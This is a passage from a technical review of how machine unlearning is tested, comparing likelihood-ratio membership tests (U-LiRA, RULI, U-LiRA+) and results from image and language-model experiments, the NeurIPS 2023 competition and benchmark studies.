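Naderloui and colleagues built their testing framework, RULI, around this distinction. They describe three games between a challenger, who trains and unlearns the model, and a tester:

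- Game 1 is the membership game that Hayes and colleagues use, in which the tester has no say over the examples.
- Game 2 lets the tester choose a set of target examples first, such as ones that models tend to memorise strongly. The challenger unlearns the targets that were in the training data. The coin then decides between a removed target and one that was never in the training data, and the tester again queries the unlearned model.
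- Game 3 also uses chosen targets, but the coin decides which model answers as well. For a removed target, the answer comes from the unlearned model. For a target that was never in the training data, it comes from a model that has not gone through unlearning at all.

RULI has one likelihood ratio for Game 2 and another for Game 3:

Λ = p(f | Q_u) / p(f | Q_h)

Ψ = p(f | Q_u) / p(f | Q_R)

Here f is the model that answers the query. Q_u is the distribution of models that trained on the example and then unlearned it. Q_h is the distribution of models that never trained on the example but unlearned others, and Q_R is the distribution of models trained without it that never went through unlearning. Naderloui and colleagues say that Λ measures privacy leakage and Ψ measures efficacy, meaning how closely unlearning approximates retraining. The name "efficacy" can mislead, because a tester who often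 wins Game 3 has shown that efficacy is poor.

The two ratios can differ in either direction. For three invented cases, the table gives the photograph's mean score under each distribution and the best accuracy that each ratio allows. All the distributions have a standard deviation of 1.

| Case | Q_u | Q_h | Q_R | Accuracy with Λ | Accuracy with Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph left a trace | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 77% | 77% |
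| Unlearning changed the whole model | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 50% | 77% |
| The two effects cancel | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 77% | 50% |

In the second case, extra fine-tuning on the retain set might have made the model more confident about dogs in general. The photograph's score is higher than it would be under a retrained model, but it would be just as high if the photograph had never been in the training data. Ψ is positive only because unlearning altered the whole model. In the third case, unlearning lowers the scores of dog photographs that were never in the training data, while the removed photograph, which started higher, ends up with the score a retrained model would give it. Comparison with retraining therefore shows no difference, but someone who knows how the unlearned model scores other images can tell that this one was in the training data.

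The second case is realistic. Naderloui and colleagues plotted both reference distributions for a dozen CIFAR-10 images. The two distributions clearly differed after each of three inexact unlearning methods, but looked alike when the developer retrained the model instead.

Λ better measures what an outsider can learn about one person, because the outsider can query only the unlearned model. Ψ is the right measure for a developer who has promised a model equivalent to a retrained one. The subtraction that defines residual memorisation also uses retrained models, so it would count the second case, even though the score there contains no information about the photograph. To attribute a difference to a particular example, a tester also needs the comparison with Q_h.

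### Which reference U-LiRA uses

Naderloui and colleagues say that U-LiRA compares unlearned models with retrained ones. They see this as a weakness because the held-out examples' scores then come from an unlearned model but are compared with scores from retrained models. Their description matches the algorithm Hayes and colleagues printed in their paper, which trains a new model without the example in every round.

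It does not seem to fit their image experiments, where the shadow models that had never seen an image had still unlearned 200 others. That is Q_h, and the ratio is in effect Λ with Gaussian curves. If so, a general change in the model cannot explain the positive results on images, because it would affect both groups. For their comparison with RULI, Naderloui and colleagues wrote their own version of U-LiRA from the printed algorithm, so it may differ somewhat from the test behind the published image results.

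The language-model experiment compared unlearned models with models that had never gone through unlearning, which makes it closer to Game 3. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned one group on a standard dataset plus three sets of 100 special examples, then unlearned one of the three sets. They fine-tuned the comparison group on the standard dataset alone. The comparison group's training data therefore lacked the 200 examples in the other two sets, and some of the detected difference could come from those examples or from a general effect of unlearning.

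### Auditing the procedure instead of the model

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can establish that data has been unlearned by examining a model, or even a record of its training. They consider a dishonest owner who wants to claim that a photograph has been removed while leaving the model unchanged.

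Each training step uses a small batch of examples and moves the weights by the average of the changes computed for those examples. Different batches can have nearly the same average. An owner with a full training log can therefore find every step whose batch included the photograph and substitute a batch without it that produces almost the same step. This creates a plausible log of a training run that never used the photograph but ended in exactly the weights the owner already had. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tested it on a small network for recognising handwritten digits, choosing the best of many random batches. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps differed from the real ones by about one part in a million, measured as a distance between weights.

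Some researchers argue that if the same weights can result from training with or without a particular photograph, the weights cannot show whether unlearning took place. The owner can only claim to have run a particular procedure, and an auditor has to verify that claim. This applies to certified methods too, since their guarantees hold only if the owner ran the algorithm. *zkUnlearner* (2025) is one attempt at such an audit. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets an owner prove it carried out a computation without revealing the data. Later work has questioned whether producing the same weights from different data, known as forging, is practical. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites findings that exact forging is unrealistic given how computers store numbers, and that forgeries are difficult to make and possible to detect.

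The argument is strong against treating a set of weights as proof, but weaker against U-LiRA, which compares how often honest training and honest unlearning produce a given score. Either can produce a score of 2.2 on the photograph, but one is about twice as likely to do so. An owner who forged the log and left the model alone would probably fail the test, because the photograph would still score about 5, as it did before unlearning. That score is about 130 times as likely under the curve for unlearned models as under the curve for models that never saw the photograph. A cleverer owner could alter the model's outputs to pass, so the test cannot replace an audit when the owner is dishonest.

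Auditing the procedure can show that the owner ran gradient ascent correctly, but not that gradient ascent removes what the model learned from the forget set. A proof would show that, but only if its assumptions hold. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested a certified method that uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would change without the forget set. Its proof assumes a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, which neural networks do not have. On CIFAR-100, their audit showed that ε was at least 142.5, higher than for any method they tested that had no guarantee.

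Hayes and colleagues see the two approaches as compatible. Their paper shares two authors, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot, with the earlier one on forging, and agrees that guarantees should rest on the algorithm. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) similarly treats empirical results as a useful addition to a certificate but insufficient alone where privacy is at stake. Most inexact methods for large networks have no certificate. For those methods, an audit can confirm what the developer did, but only a test can give evidence about whether it worked.

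## Experiments on examples drawn at random

In the main image experiment with U-LiRA, Hayes and colleagues drew their forget sets at random from one class of CIFAR-10 rather than selecting images that models memorise strongly. If the people who ask for erasure are typical of a dataset, random forget sets show how well unlearning works for most of them. But an average over random images can hide a few that a method unlearns poorly, so the results for individual images matter too.

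### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 copies of ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, each on its own random half of the 50,000 training images. About 128 models had therefore trained on any given image, and the rest had not. Each model made more than 80 passes through its data. Following earlier unlearning papers, the researchers left out the mirrored or shifted copies of images that developers usually add. The models reached about 73% accuracy on test images, which is low for this network. A network can also memorise a picture more easily when it sees the identical version 80 times, so these models had plenty of memorisation for a membership test to detect.

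Each model then unlearned 40 different forget sets, which gave 10,240 unlearned models for each method. Each forget set contained 200 dog images (class 5). Hayes and colleagues chose this arrangement because it had been the hardest for membership tests in the earlier SCRUB experiments. They used half of the unlearned models as shadow models and the other half as targets. A given dog image is in a model's training data half the time, and each forget set contains 200 of the roughly 2,500 dog images in that data, so each image should appear in about 205 of the 5,120 shadow forget sets. After they discarded failed unlearning runs, 128 was the largest number of scores they could collect for every image.

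The comparison covered gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set, NegGrad+, SCRUB, l1-sparse unlearning, and CF-k and EU-k, which both freeze the network's early layers. CF-k fine-tunes the remaining layers on the retain set, while EU-k resets and retrains them. Hayes and colleagues searched a grid of settings for each method so that a poor choice of learning rate would not decide the outcome.

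For comparison, they ran the population test of Kurmanji and colleagues, training its classifier on 100 removed dog images and 100 held-out ones and scoring it on another 100 of each. They had tried the other population tests in the literature, and this one did best. It also had an advantage over U-LiRA because they trained it on correctly labelled outputs of the model being tested, whereas U-LiRA had to rely on shadow models.

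### Accuracy before and after unlearning

Before any unlearning, both tests were right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB or l1-sparse unlearning, the population test's accuracy fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected if unlearning had succeeded. U-LiRA's advantage over chance was two to three times larger than the population test's, so its accuracy cannot have been much above 65%. The two methods therefore removed a good part of the original 28-point advantage, but less than the population test measured.

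An invented example shows why the tests can agree before unlearning and disagree afterwards. Three dog photographs of different difficulty have average confidence scores of 0, 3 and 6 under models that never saw them. Training on them raises all three averages to 9, and unlearning lowers them to 1, 4 and 7. Every distribution of scores has a standard deviation of 1. The population test uses the best single threshold for all three photographs, while the per-example test uses the best threshold for each.

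| | Population test | Per-example test |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 96% | 98% |
| After unlearning | 57% | 69% |

Before unlearning, every training photograph scores higher than even the easiest held-out one, so a single threshold near 7 works well. After unlearning, each photograph scores only slightly above its own reference distribution, so a threshold that suits one is useless for the other two. The per-example test's advantage over chance is then almost three times that of the single-threshold test, as it was in the real experiment.

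The two tests ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order. A developer choosing between two methods may therefore be able to use the test that needs less compute, but it will not show whether the better method is good enough. The version of U-LiRA that Naderloui and colleagues wrote for their comparison with RULI gave much lower figures for leakage than these.

### Images that become easier to detect

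Hayes and colleagues also measured how unlearning changed the membership probability of each of the 5,000 dog images in the training set. For each image, they averaged the change across 100 target models that had unlearned it. Ideal unlearning would bring the probability to one half.

CF-k, with the settings used, barely changed the probability for most images. The other methods generally lowered it for a large share of images, with SCRUB and l1-sparse unlearning lowering it for the most. But every method also raised it for some images, so the people in those photographs would have been harder to identify as part of the training data if nobody had tried to remove them.

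Over-forgetting can create a trace of an example that was barely memorised before unlearning. Suppose a sharp, ordinary photograph scores 3 on average in models that were not trained on it and 3.2 in models that were, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The photograph is barely memorised, and its average membership probability is about 0.5. If unlearning then lowers its score to 1.5, the average probability rises to about 0.7.

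After SCRUB, most of the 5,000 dog images still had an average membership probability above one half. Hayes and colleagues repeated this part of the experiment with cars and trucks. SCRUB again lowered the risk overall, but some images in each class stayed far above one half.

They attribute this to models unlearning different examples at different rates, while the methods use an average, such as accuracy on the whole forget set, to decide when to stop. Suppose a model matches a retrained one on a sharp photograph after two passes of unlearning and on a blurred photograph after eight. Stopping after five over-forgets the first and leaves the second partly memorised, even if their average looks right. Runs also vary randomly, so even a well-chosen stopping point will not suit every run.

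Hayes and colleagues tried a simple form of per-example stopping on a language model, dropping each example from unlearning once it had reached its reference level. Many of the dropped examples kept changing because unlearning the others altered the same weights, and U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

The purpose of unlearning determines how serious this uneven effect is. A method that helps most people and harms a few lowers the average risk, so someone comparing methods might reasonably prefer it. Under the GDPR, however, each person has their own right to erasure, and a lower average risk does not help someone whose photograph has become easier to detect. Unlearning can also make retained images easier to detect, even though nobody asked for their removal.

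### The NeurIPS unlearning competition

A public competition held in late 2023 as part of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, evaluated a much wider range of methods one example at a time. It drew 1,121 teams, and *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) analysed the leading entries. The teams started with a ResNet-18 model that estimates a person's age group from a photograph of their face, and had to make it forget some of the people in its training data. The forget set was about 2% of that data. The organisers put all of a person's photographs in either the forget set or the retain set, as a real erasure request would require. An entry could use only about a fifth of the time retraining would take.

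The scoring method is closely related to U-LiRA. For each removed photograph, the organisers collected confidence scores from 512 unlearned models and 512 retrained ones, or 1,024 of each in the later analysis. They then tried many decision rules on those scores, whereas U-LiRA fits Gaussians to them. Some rules used a single threshold, and others used two and separated the scores between them from those outside. For each rule, the organisers used the inequalities behind certified unlearning, with δ fixed at a small value, to calculate the smallest ε compatible with the rule's error rates. They kept the largest ε across all rules.

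The organisers gave each photograph a score that halved with every 0.5 increase in ε, so a photograph with an ε of 3.2 scored a sixteenth as much as one with an ε of 1.2. They averaged the scores over the forget set. They then multiplied the average by the unlearned model's accuracy relative to that of a retrained model, once for the retain set and once for the test set, to stop entrants winning with an inaccurate model.

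Unlike U-LiRA's accuracy, the score measures how well a method handles one particular forget request, not random requests in general, because all the models share one dataset and one forget set. It also uses freshly retrained models for comparison, so a general change in the model's behaviour on faces counts against a method.

Several of the leading entries beat SCRUB, NegGrad+, l1-sparse unlearning and the other published methods, both on forgetting alone and after the adjustment for accuracy. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the entrants had repeatedly refined their methods to improve this score. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers tuned the published methods on the same score, but tried only a small grid of settings.

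Most of the leading entries erase by resetting some of the model's weights or adding random noise to them, then restore accuracy by training on the retain set. The entry with the best forgetting score, known as Sebastian, reset the 99% of weights with the smallest values. Replacing that many weights comes close to retraining, so its success at forgetting is not very surprising. Its score also fell the most when adjusted for accuracy.

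Even the leading entries left some people poorly protected. For several methods, ε varied widely from one photograph to another. An entry called Forget left very few photographs with an ε above 4, but other top entries left more. At an ε of 4, some decision rule has an outcome that is about 55 times as likely for one kind of model as for the other. The organisers had considered scoring each method by its worst photograph but decided against it, partly because many methods were similar in the worst case and differed mainly on the other photographs. The gains that won the competition may therefore have done little for the people who were least protected.

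The competition also gave further evidence against relying on accuracy. Retrained models classified 85.6% of the forget set correctly, compared with 93.6% for models after simple fine-tuning. That gap correctly indicated that fine-tuning performed poorly. But among the other methods, several with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores.

Triantafillou and colleagues then tested the methods on a second dataset, of handwritten letters and digits, with little or no retuning. Only some of the leading entries still beat the published methods. Sebastian remained one of the strongest. A small search found no settings that worked well for the entry that had won the competition. An older and simpler method, which assigns random labels to the forget set and then fine-tunes on the retain set, did better than some of the top entries.

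### Eighteen methods in Deep Unlearn

In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) compared 18 unlearning methods, including seven from the competition, to find ones that work reliably in many settings. They used five image datasets, testing ResNet-18 on all five and TinyViT, a small network with a different design, on four. They applied each method to ten separately trained models to unlearn a random 10% of the training data. For each method, they tried 300 combinations of settings and chose those that came closest to retraining in accuracy and did best against a population test.

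U-LiRA was too expensive to run on everything. They ranked the methods by accuracy and the population test, and ran U-LiRA only on the best performers, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Two methods stood out:

- Masked Small Gradients, which came second in the competition, combines the training signals for keeping the retain set and for unlearning the forget set. It resets the weights that receive the weakest combined signal and then trains on the retain set.
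- Convolution Transpose flips the small grids of weights that the network uses to detect visual patterns, swapping their rows and columns, and then trains on the retain set. It came fifth in the competition, but Triantafillou and colleagues left it out of their analysis because they could not reproduce it.

The results for ResNet-18 show how close the two came to retraining on accuracy and the population test. All figures are percentages.

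| Dataset and model | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on test set | Population test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 96 | 85 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | 87 | 87 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10, Masked Small Gradients | 85 | 83 | 51 |
| CIFAR-10, Convolution Transpose | 82 | 81 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100, original | 98 | 56 | 73 |
| CIFAR-100, retrained | 55 | 55 | 49 |
| CIFAR-100, Masked Small Gradients | 38 | 38 | 50 |
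| CIFAR-100, Convolution Transpose | 53 | 53 | 49 |

On CIFAR-10, the population test was right only 55% of the time even before unlearning, compared with more than 78% in Hayes and colleagues' experiment. Cadet and colleagues trained with randomly cropped and mirrored images, which makes a particular picture harder to memorise and probably explains much of the difference. Because accuracy started low, a fall to 50% or 51% after unlearning is a small improvement.

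On CIFAR-100, where there was more memorisation to remove, the population test missed a different problem. Masked Small Gradients brought the test's result to exactly 50%, but the model's accuracy was 17 percentage points below that of retrained models on both the forget set and the test set. The population test does not detect damage that affects removed and held-out images equally, even though the damaged model is plainly not equivalent to a retrained one.

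To run U-LiRA, Cadet and colleagues trained 64 models and used each method to unlearn ten forget sets from each model, producing 640 unlearned models per method. They concluded that Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose resist the test. They did not conclude this about fine-tuning on the retain set, although, like the other two methods, it had brought the population test to 50% on CIFAR-10.

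This result is more favourable than the one Hayes and colleagues reported for SCRUB, but the conditions were easier for unlearning. The models for the U-LiRA test were trained for 91 passes, half as many as the other CIFAR-10 models in the study, so they had less opportunity to memorise. The test also had less data. If each forget set is a tenth of the training data, an image appears in at most 64 of them on average, and those have to supply both shadow and target models, whereas Hayes and colleagues had 128 shadow scores for each image from removal alone. Cadet and colleagues warn that inexact methods are only as strong as the attacks used to test them, and that stronger attacks may reveal more.

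They also found that, in ResNet-18 models retrained without the forget set, the population test identified 10% of that set's CIFAR-100 images as removed examples in all ten runs. Deciding by coin toss would do so for about 0.1% of images. None of these models had been trained on the images, so the test must have been responding to something else about them, such as how easy they are to classify.

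The population test flagged some images in all ten runs for as many as 13 of the 18 methods. Cadet and colleagues take this as a sign that certain images are hard for many methods to unlearn. They may be right, but the test might also flag some of these images in a retrained model.

### Different targets for different images

If a uniform procedure over-forgets some images and leaves others partly memorised, a method that treats them differently ought to do better. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* proposes one, with the abbreviation GSUO. It sorts the removed images by how confident the original model is about them and gives each group its own target:

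- For a high-confidence image, the target mixes the original prediction with equal probabilities for every class. The model should become less sure of the right answer, but will often still give it.
- For a low-confidence image, the target is the typical prediction for the most similar other class, because a model that never saw the image might well mistake it for that class.

The method trains the model towards these targets and then fine-tunes it on the retain set.

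In one experiment, GSUO removed 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-18 model in about 7 seconds, while retraining took 230. The unlearned model was right on 82.25% of the forget set and 82.08% of the test set, a gap of 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.63 for the retrained model. A population test on the unlearned model performed close to chance. Accuracy on the forget set stayed at 95.62% when the experimenters treated all the removed images as high-confidence, and at 98.8% when they treated them all as low-confidence. This supports treating high- and low-confidence images differently, though only as measured by accuracy.

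The unlearning method looked worse under U-LiRA. The test followed the design of Hayes and colleagues, with 256 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, but drew its forget sets from a fixed pool of 1,000 dog images. Five forget sets per model were then enough to give each image 128 shadow scores as a removed example, so the test needed 1,280 unlearned models instead of 10,240. The drawback is that those 128 scores come from only about 60 separately trained models, because an image in a model's training data has a 40% chance of entering each of that model's five forget sets.

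The paper reports its result as an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen removed case gets a higher likelihood ratio than a randomly chosen held-out case. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. GSUO had the lowest AUC of the methods compared, at 0.749, while retraining would give about 0.5. GSUO's AUC is therefore about halfway between perfect unlearning and perfect detection, and the paper acknowledges that the method falls short of retraining.

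GSUO's AUC of 0.749 corresponds to an attack accuracy of about 68%, assuming two Gaussians with equal spreads. This is no better than the accuracy of at most about 65% that Hayes and colleagues' results imply for SCRUB, even though GSUO beat SCRUB within its own experiment. The conversion is rough because the published AUC pools many images, but it suggests that U-LiRA results are more useful for comparing methods within one study than across studies.

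### Why the shadow models must unlearn too

When a method paper reports LiRA or U-LiRA results near chance, readers also need to check whether the "in" shadow models went through unlearning, as they did in the GSUO experiment. Without that step, the test is ordinary LiRA, even if it is called U-LiRA.

For the photograph in the worked example, LiRA's threshold is 3, halfway between the average scores of models trained on the photograph without unlearning (5) and models never trained on it (1). Unlearned models average 2.5, so LiRA flags only 31% of them, along with 2% of the models never trained on the photograph. Its accuracy is 64%, compared with 77% for U-LiRA. If the unlearning method over-forgets and lowers the unlearned models' average score to −0.5, LiRA's accuracy drops to 49%, while U-LiRA's stays at 77%.

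Measuring AUC instead of accuracy does not solve the problem. Suppose a method leaves the scores of half the removed photographs at 2.5 and over-forgets the other half, lowering their scores to −0.5. This is an extreme version of the uneven effect that Hayes and colleagues found. LiRA treats every high score as a sign of membership, so its successes on the first half cancel its failures on the second, and its AUC is exactly 0.50. U-LiRA uses shadow models to estimate which way each photograph's score moved, and its AUC is 0.86.

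## Experiments on planted and strongly memorised examples

Most training examples leave little for unlearning to remove. About two-thirds of the ImageNet photographs that Feldman and Zhang studied had memorisation scores below 0.3, and a model's output on a photograph with a score near zero is almost the same whether or not the model trained on it. Such examples make up most of a random forget set, so they dominate the average. If a test does no better than chance on 950 of 1,000 removed photographs and is right 95% of the time on the other 50, its overall accuracy is 52.25%. That looks like successful unlearning even though 50 people have hardly any protection.

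The CIFAR-10 experiment by Hayes and colleagues included at least one image that U-LiRA usually detected after unlearning. Its average membership probability was above 0.9 across 100 models that had unlearned it with SCRUB, though U-LiRA's accuracy over all the images was at most about 65%. The 100 models differed only in the order of their training data, but the test still missed the image in ten of them.

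Some testers therefore use planted examples, or canaries, which they insert into the training data or select from it because a model is likely to memorise them strongly. Invented canaries are also useful for testing language models, which are trained on huge collections of public text. A tester can rarely be sure that an ordinary "held-out" text was absent from such a collection, but can be fairly sure that a newly invented salary was. However, results from canaries don't describe a typical person's data.

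### Three kinds of planted text in PaLM 2

Hayes and colleagues started with PaLM 2 S, a version of a language model that Google released in 2023, and fine-tuned it on LIMA, a set of 1,000 prompts with high-quality responses. To these they added 300 prompts and responses of their own, in three sets of 100:

- strings of 100 random letters and digits
- invented personal data, such as the annual salary of a Jane Doe
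- false or harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as that the moon is made of cheddar cheese and cardboard

After fine-tuning for 15 passes through the data, the model completed every planted prompt with the planted response when it always chose the most likely next token. This is much stronger memorisation than in the image experiments, where the models only had to give the right label.

The researchers then removed one set at a time, using either gradient ascent or fine-tuning on the retain set, and ran the test after each of ten passes of unlearning. They repeated the fine-tuning 20 times with the data in a different order each time. For comparison, they fine-tuned another 20 models on LIMA alone. Ten models of each kind served as shadow models and the other ten as targets, so each accuracy figure is based on 2,000 decisions, 100 per target model. The test used the model's loss on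 each example instead of the confidence score.

For the personal data and the false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy fell slowly as unlearning went on but stayed near or above 80%. For the personal data, it was still close to 80% after the tenth pass. The population test was much less accurate, as it had been on images, and would again have made unlearning look successful.

The random strings behaved differently. If the characters are drawn from upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits, a model that has never seen a string can do no better than give each character a probability of 1 in 62. A model that has memorised the string does far better, so unlearning has a wide gap in loss to close. Two passes of unlearning closed most of it. The losses of the removed strings then overlapped heavily with those in the comparison models, and U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply. But further unlearning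 over-forgot the strings, raising their losses above the comparison level, and U-LiRA was soon detecting them with 100% accuracy.

A developer removing the strings would have had to stop at almost exactly the second pass, while ten passes were too few for the personal data, so no single number of passes would have worked well for a forget set containing both.

It is less clear which method over-forgot the strings. Hayes and colleagues attribute the dip at the second pass to fine-tuning on the retain set, which is surprising because that method never trains against the removed strings. Gradient ascent would be the more natural cause of such strong over-forgetting. They also do not always label the two methods consistently. In a later experiment on the same strings, they name gradient ascent in the text but fine-tuning in the figure caption.

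The design probably made detection easier than it would be in practice, because all the models started from the same pre-trained weights and models of the same kind used the same fine-tuning data. Only the order of the data varied, whereas each CIFAR-10 model had trained on a different random half of the images. The same shift in loss is easier to detect when the models vary less. If unlearning leaves an example's average loss 0.5 away from the reference, the best possible accuracy is about 60% when the losses have a standard deviation of 1, and 89% when it is 0.2.

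The 100 false answers also include groups of related examples. Ten recommend an invented laptop called the NovaGlide, ten praise an invented neuroscientist called Alice Mindwalker, and ten are wrong translations into Spanish. Examples that repeat one claim reinforce each other during training. Unlearning may also succeed or fail on them together, so the 2,000 decisions provide less evidence than 2,000 independent ones would.

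### Whether LIMA alone is a fair reference

To remove the personal data by retraining, a developer would fine-tune PaLM 2 on LIMA plus the random strings and the false answers. The comparison models lacked those 200 examples and also had less training. With batches of 64 and 15 passes over the data, 1,300 examples give about 305 weight updates and 1,000 give about 234.

This could matter for the personal data because many of the planted false answers are single confident sentences, as are statements like the one about Jane Doe's salary. A model trained on the false answers might assign a higher probability to such sentences than a model trained only on LIMA's responses, even if its training data never mentioned Jane Doe.

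An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the sentence about the salary has an average loss of 3.0 in models fine-tuned on LIMA alone, 2.6 in properly retrained models and 2.2 in unlearned models, all with a standard deviation of 0.3. Comparing the unlearned models with the LIMA models gives an accuracy of 91%, while comparing them with the retrained models gives 75%. Perfect unlearning would bring the average loss to 2.6, but the LIMA comparison would still be right 75% of the time, so no unlearning method could bring its accuracy close to 50%.

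The published accuracies don't show how close the real floor was to 80%. The slow decline for the personal data could mean that unlearning had barely started to remove the memorisation, or that the decline was towards a high floor. The first explanation is more likely because the model could recite all the personal data before unlearning. Settling the question would require fine-tuning 60 more models, 20 for each of the three sets, on LIMA and the other two sets.

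The 200 missing examples should matter less for the random strings, because a model can't learn from ordinary sentences which random character comes next. The near-overlap at the second pass also suggests that the floor was low at that point, unless two effects cancelled out.

The later rise to 100% has a different problem. Hayes and colleagues suggest, when explaining their attempt at a better method, that the model was learning to give any random string a large loss. If so, a fresh string, never in the training data, would have a large loss too. An outsider might then struggle to tell a removed string from a fresh one, even though the model clearly differs from one fine-tuned on LIMA. This is RULI's distinction between efficacy and privacy leakage. A test for leakage would plant only half the strings, unlearn those, and compare them with the other half in the same models.

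### Unlearning that anticipates the test

Hayes and colleagues ran their experiment with per-example stopping on the random strings. They calculated each string's average log probability under models that had never trained on the strings. Then they ran gradient ascent, including a string at each step only if its log probability under the model was still above that average. They stopped the ascent once more than half the strings had dropped out.

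U-LiRA's accuracy was more than 75%, which was lower than for gradient ascent without the rule but still far above the target of 50%. Many strings kept losing probability after they had dropped out.

The rule cannot raise a string's probability once it has fallen too low, and correcting that would mean training on the text that the developer is trying to remove. The rule also targets only the average loss. Two sets of models can have the same average loss on a string but differ in how much their losses vary, and U-LiRA can detect that difference.

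The method is also impractical, because calculating the targets requires models trained without the forget set, and a developer who had such a model could simply release it. The experiment is more useful as a diagnosis. It shows that knowing the right target for each example is not enough when the updates for one example affect the others. Other methods might still work, since the experiment tested only one simple rule on one unusual kind of text.

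### Mislabelled texts and U-LiRA+

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, argue that randomly chosen texts make poor test cases because texts overlap so much. A model trained on thousands of comments by teenagers will often label a new one correctly and confidently. They call this "false memory" because the model behaves as if it had trained on a text it never saw. If a test cannot separate removed texts from unseen ones even before unlearning, its failure to separate them afterwards is little evidence that the model has forgotten the removed texts.

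U-LiRA+, Du and colleagues' version of the test, uses the same likelihood ratio but applies it to deliberately mislabelled texts, which they regard as the most vulnerable in a dataset. The tester gives every text in a set the wrong label and inserts a random half of them into the training data. After training and unlearning, the tester tries to tell which texts were inserted. A comment that obviously comes from a teenager but is labelled "old" is a good planted example, because a model has no reason to give it that label unless it trained on it.

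Du and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight language models, OPT-1.3b and Pythia-1.4b, to predict whether a comment's writer was young or old, or had a low or high income. Simulated commenters based on GPT-4 wrote the comments, so they were unlikely to be in either model's pretraining data. To check, Du and colleagues prompted the models with the first half of each of 100 comments. The models' continuations had almost no words in common with the originals.

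The training was light, with only two passes, and the models labelled 85% to 89% of new comments correctly. Du and colleagues then removed about 1% of the data, which was some 32 texts from the age dataset. Besides retraining, they tested gradient ascent and three other inexact methods:

- KL maximisation pushes the model's predictions on the removed texts away from those of the original model.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the removed texts as responses that the model should learn to avoid, with a limit on how far it moves from the original.
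- The task vector method first trains a copy even harder on the removed texts, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

The table gives the true positive rate, in per cent, at a 0.1% false positive rate on the age dataset. "Ordinary" means U-LiRA on correctly labelled texts, and "mislabelled" means U-LiRA+.

| | OPT, ordinary | OPT, mislabelled | Pythia, ordinary | Pythia, mislabelled |
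|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 21.0 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 66.8 |
| Retraining | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.6 | 17.2 | 12.6 | 59.0 |
| KL maximisation | 1.7 | 13.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| NPO | 12.2 | 29.2 | 8.0 | 66.2 |
| Task vector | 17.7 | 54.6 | 14.1 | 63.5 |

Gradient ascent on OPT provides the clearest evidence for testing with hard examples. It appears to remove nearly all trace of ordinary texts, but the test still detects about one in six mislabelled texts with no false positives. The highest detection rate in the study, on the income dataset, was above 70%.

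Part of that difference existed before unlearning, when the mislabelled texts were already easier to detect. Gradient ascent on OPT left 8% of the original detection rate for ordinary texts and 36% for mislabelled ones, so the mislabelled texts were also harder to remove. NPO showed the same pattern on Pythia, leaving 51% for ordinary texts and 99% for mislabelled ones, but on OPT it left about 60% for both. These ratios are only a rough guide to how much memorisation remains, because detection rates do not rise in proportion to memorisation.

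The task vector method made the mislabelled texts in OPT easier to detect than before unlearning. On Pythia, KL maximisation reduced the detection rate to 0.2%, about as low as retraining. This result is an exception to Du and colleagues' conclusion that inexact methods fail across the settings they tried. KL maximisation may have succeeded, or a single large update may have damaged the model enough to make its outputs uninformative. Only the model's accuracy after unlearning would show which.

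Du and colleagues trained 100 models, each on a random half of the planted texts, and used 85 as shadow models and 15 as targets. For any given text, about 42 shadow models had unlearned it and the rest had unlearned other planted texts. This gives the experiment a better reference than the PaLM 2 one, because if unlearning changes how a model treats all mislabelled texts, both groups change. The low rates after retraining also rule out a hidden difference between the two halves.

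A false positive rate of 0.1% is hard to measure with a test of this size. Fifteen target models and 64 texts give 960 decisions. Nearly all the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/476, which suggests that 476 decisions concerned removed texts and 484 concerned unseen ones. Since 0.1% of 484 is less than one, the test can allow no false positives at that rate. The table therefore shows the share of removed texts that the test ranked above every unseen text, and a single unseen text with an unusually high ratio could lower any of these figures a great deal. Large differences, such as 0.6% against 54.6%, are reliable enough, but the gap between 63.5% and 66.2% is weak evidence of a real difference.

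The detection rates also don't show the direction of the shift, meaning whether unlearning went too far or not far enough. With about 32 removed texts and batches of 32, gradient ascent's four passes make only about four weight updates, at ten times the learning rate of the original training, and KL maximisation makes only one. Such coarse steps could easily stop short on one text and overshoot on another. The highest figure therefore supports the claim that over 70% of unlearned texts remain detectable, but not that the model still remembers 70% of them.

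Mislabelled texts are also a particular kind of hard example. The test detects whether the model still associates a text with its wrong label, but a person asking for erasure is more likely to worry about what the text says. Real datasets do contain labelling errors, though, and if an unlearning method cannot remove their influence, there is no obvious reason to expect it to remove the influence of other rare examples.

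### Strongly memorised targets in ordinary datasets

RULI, the test from Naderloui and colleagues, can target existing examples that models tend to memorise strongly, so it does not need invented ones. This is closer to the situation a person with an unusual photograph would face. They tested it on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and 200 classes) and WikiText-103 (a collection of Wikipedia articles for training language models).

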